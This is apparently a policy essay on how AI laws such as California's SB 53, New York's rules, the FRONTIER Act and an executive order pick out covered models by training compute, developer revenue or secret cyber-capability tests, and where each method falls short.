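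Xiaomi's open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro tied for first place with xAI's closed model Grok 4.7 across all three cyber tests, at 56 points. It has 42 billion active parameters, which suggests that it was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. It also has an advantage for attackers, because nobody can cut off their access to it.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this, because they need only claim that compute is a practical way to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and without knowing which dangers will matter. The calculation also leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "severe risks to public safety". Anderljung and colleagues made roughly this case in 2023.

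California's legislators also meant to leave some models out of SB 53. They wrote in its findings that the law should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". According to a California Assembly analysis, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold was one of the changes they made to the bill to address opponents' concerns.

The reply works well against complaints that a threshold covers harmless models. If a model above 10^26 turns out to be safe, its developer has wasted some time on paperwork. The reply is much less convincing on dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter has already let them through before the closer look. California and New York have no second stage, so a developer cannot get its model out of the category by showing that it is harmless, and neither state can bring in a smaller model that has proved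 dangerous. SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their other models, which leaves out a company like Mistral that probably has no frontier model.

It is also less certain than it was that developers can know the total in advance, because they may keep training a model after release. Mistral, for example, kept training Large 4 after releasing the preview. A developer that launches a model at 9 x 10^25 operations and then adds another month of reinforcement learning may push a product that people already use over the threshold. It can plan for this by leaving a margin below the threshold, but that lower figure then becomes its limit in practice.

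Legislators could make a modest change and apply the duties to every general-purpose model from a company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. That would cover distilled models and a case like GPT-5 without any new measurement. It would not cover Mistral or the Chinese developers, for which a state would need either a lower threshold or a test of what the model can do. A threshold of 10^25 would require many more companies to do the paperwork, and better algorithms would soon make that number too high as well.

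### Revenue tests

Revenue determines which developers have the heavier duties in California and New York. Lawmakers assume that companies with large sales can afford to comply and that others probably can't. Revenue is also easy to check, at least for companies that publish audited accounts, and a developer with more paying customers has more users who might misuse its model.

Revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is, and investment can replace sales for years. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, none of which is revenue. A laboratory that spent the same amount on a model above 10^26 operations but had hardly any sales would be exempt from the safety framework requirement and the fines in both California and New York. Such a company is not behind the frontier, so the legislators' stated reason for sparing small companies does not apply to it. If it uses the model only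 for internal research, California won't receive the summaries of internal risk that large developers must send.

The FRONTIER Act would also leave this laboratory in its lowest tier, because the middle tier requires revenue as well as spending. But the lowest tier is stricter than California's equivalent, because every frontier developer would have to publish its risk assessments for a model it deploys, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. California requires this only of large frontier developers.

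California counts revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that launches a product in January and earns $600 million by June is therefore not a large developer until the following January, unless its affiliates earned enough the year before. The delay covers the first months after launch, when the public may know least about a model.

Supporters of revenue tests are right that start-ups and universities need some protection, but those that can train frontier models hardly need it. Even if a run of 10^26 operations cost only $25 million, a laboratory that could pay for it could also pay a few people to write a safety framework. Any test will have awkward cases, but one that covered companies with either high revenue or high spending, as Anthropic has proposed, would fix most of the problem.

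California could use its yearly review to cover laboratories that have ample funding but too little revenue to qualify now. Under the law, the state's technology department should recommend changes so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers, and a laboratory with billions of dollars in the bank is well-resourced in any ordinary sense. But the legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents while it was working on the bill, so a recommendation to widen the category would probably meet the same opposition.

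### Secret capability tests

A capability test avoids most of the objections to compute and revenue thresholds. If a model can break into a well-defended network, it doesn't matter whether its developer used a huge training run, clever reinforcement learning or distillation, or how much revenue the developer has. Of the five definitions, only the executive order's is designed to cover a model that is cheap to train but very good at hacking.

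The results depend heavily on how the models are tested. Astra scored 0% on CyberGym-E2E because the version tested refused the tasks. The NSA would presumably ask for a version that doesn't refuse, but the order does not require this, and the framework that might require it is secret. Ordinary differences in method matter too. Three sources give the preview of Large 4 scores of 22.7%, 27% and 28% on the same version of Terminal-Bench, so it would meet a 25% threshold on two of the scores but not the third.

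Secrecy is partly justified, since a developer could train a model on published questions. But independent researchers often find mistakes in public benchmarks, and they can't do that for tests they can't see. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could correct some errors and help companies predict how their next model will do. Whether officials have shared any is not public.

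The NSA needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased closed model. But anyone has been able to download Large 4's open weights since 29 October, so the agency could start the process by testing the model without asking Mistral. By then, a designation would be too late to lead to a review before release, which is the main thing the order offers. At most, American officials would learn which attacks to prepare for.

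A model can also change between the test and the release. A developer might submit a preview that falls just short of the threshold, train it for three more weeks and release a model that would have met it. Large 4 gained 13 points on Terminal-Bench in three weeks. The order has no rule on when a developer should submit a model for retesting.
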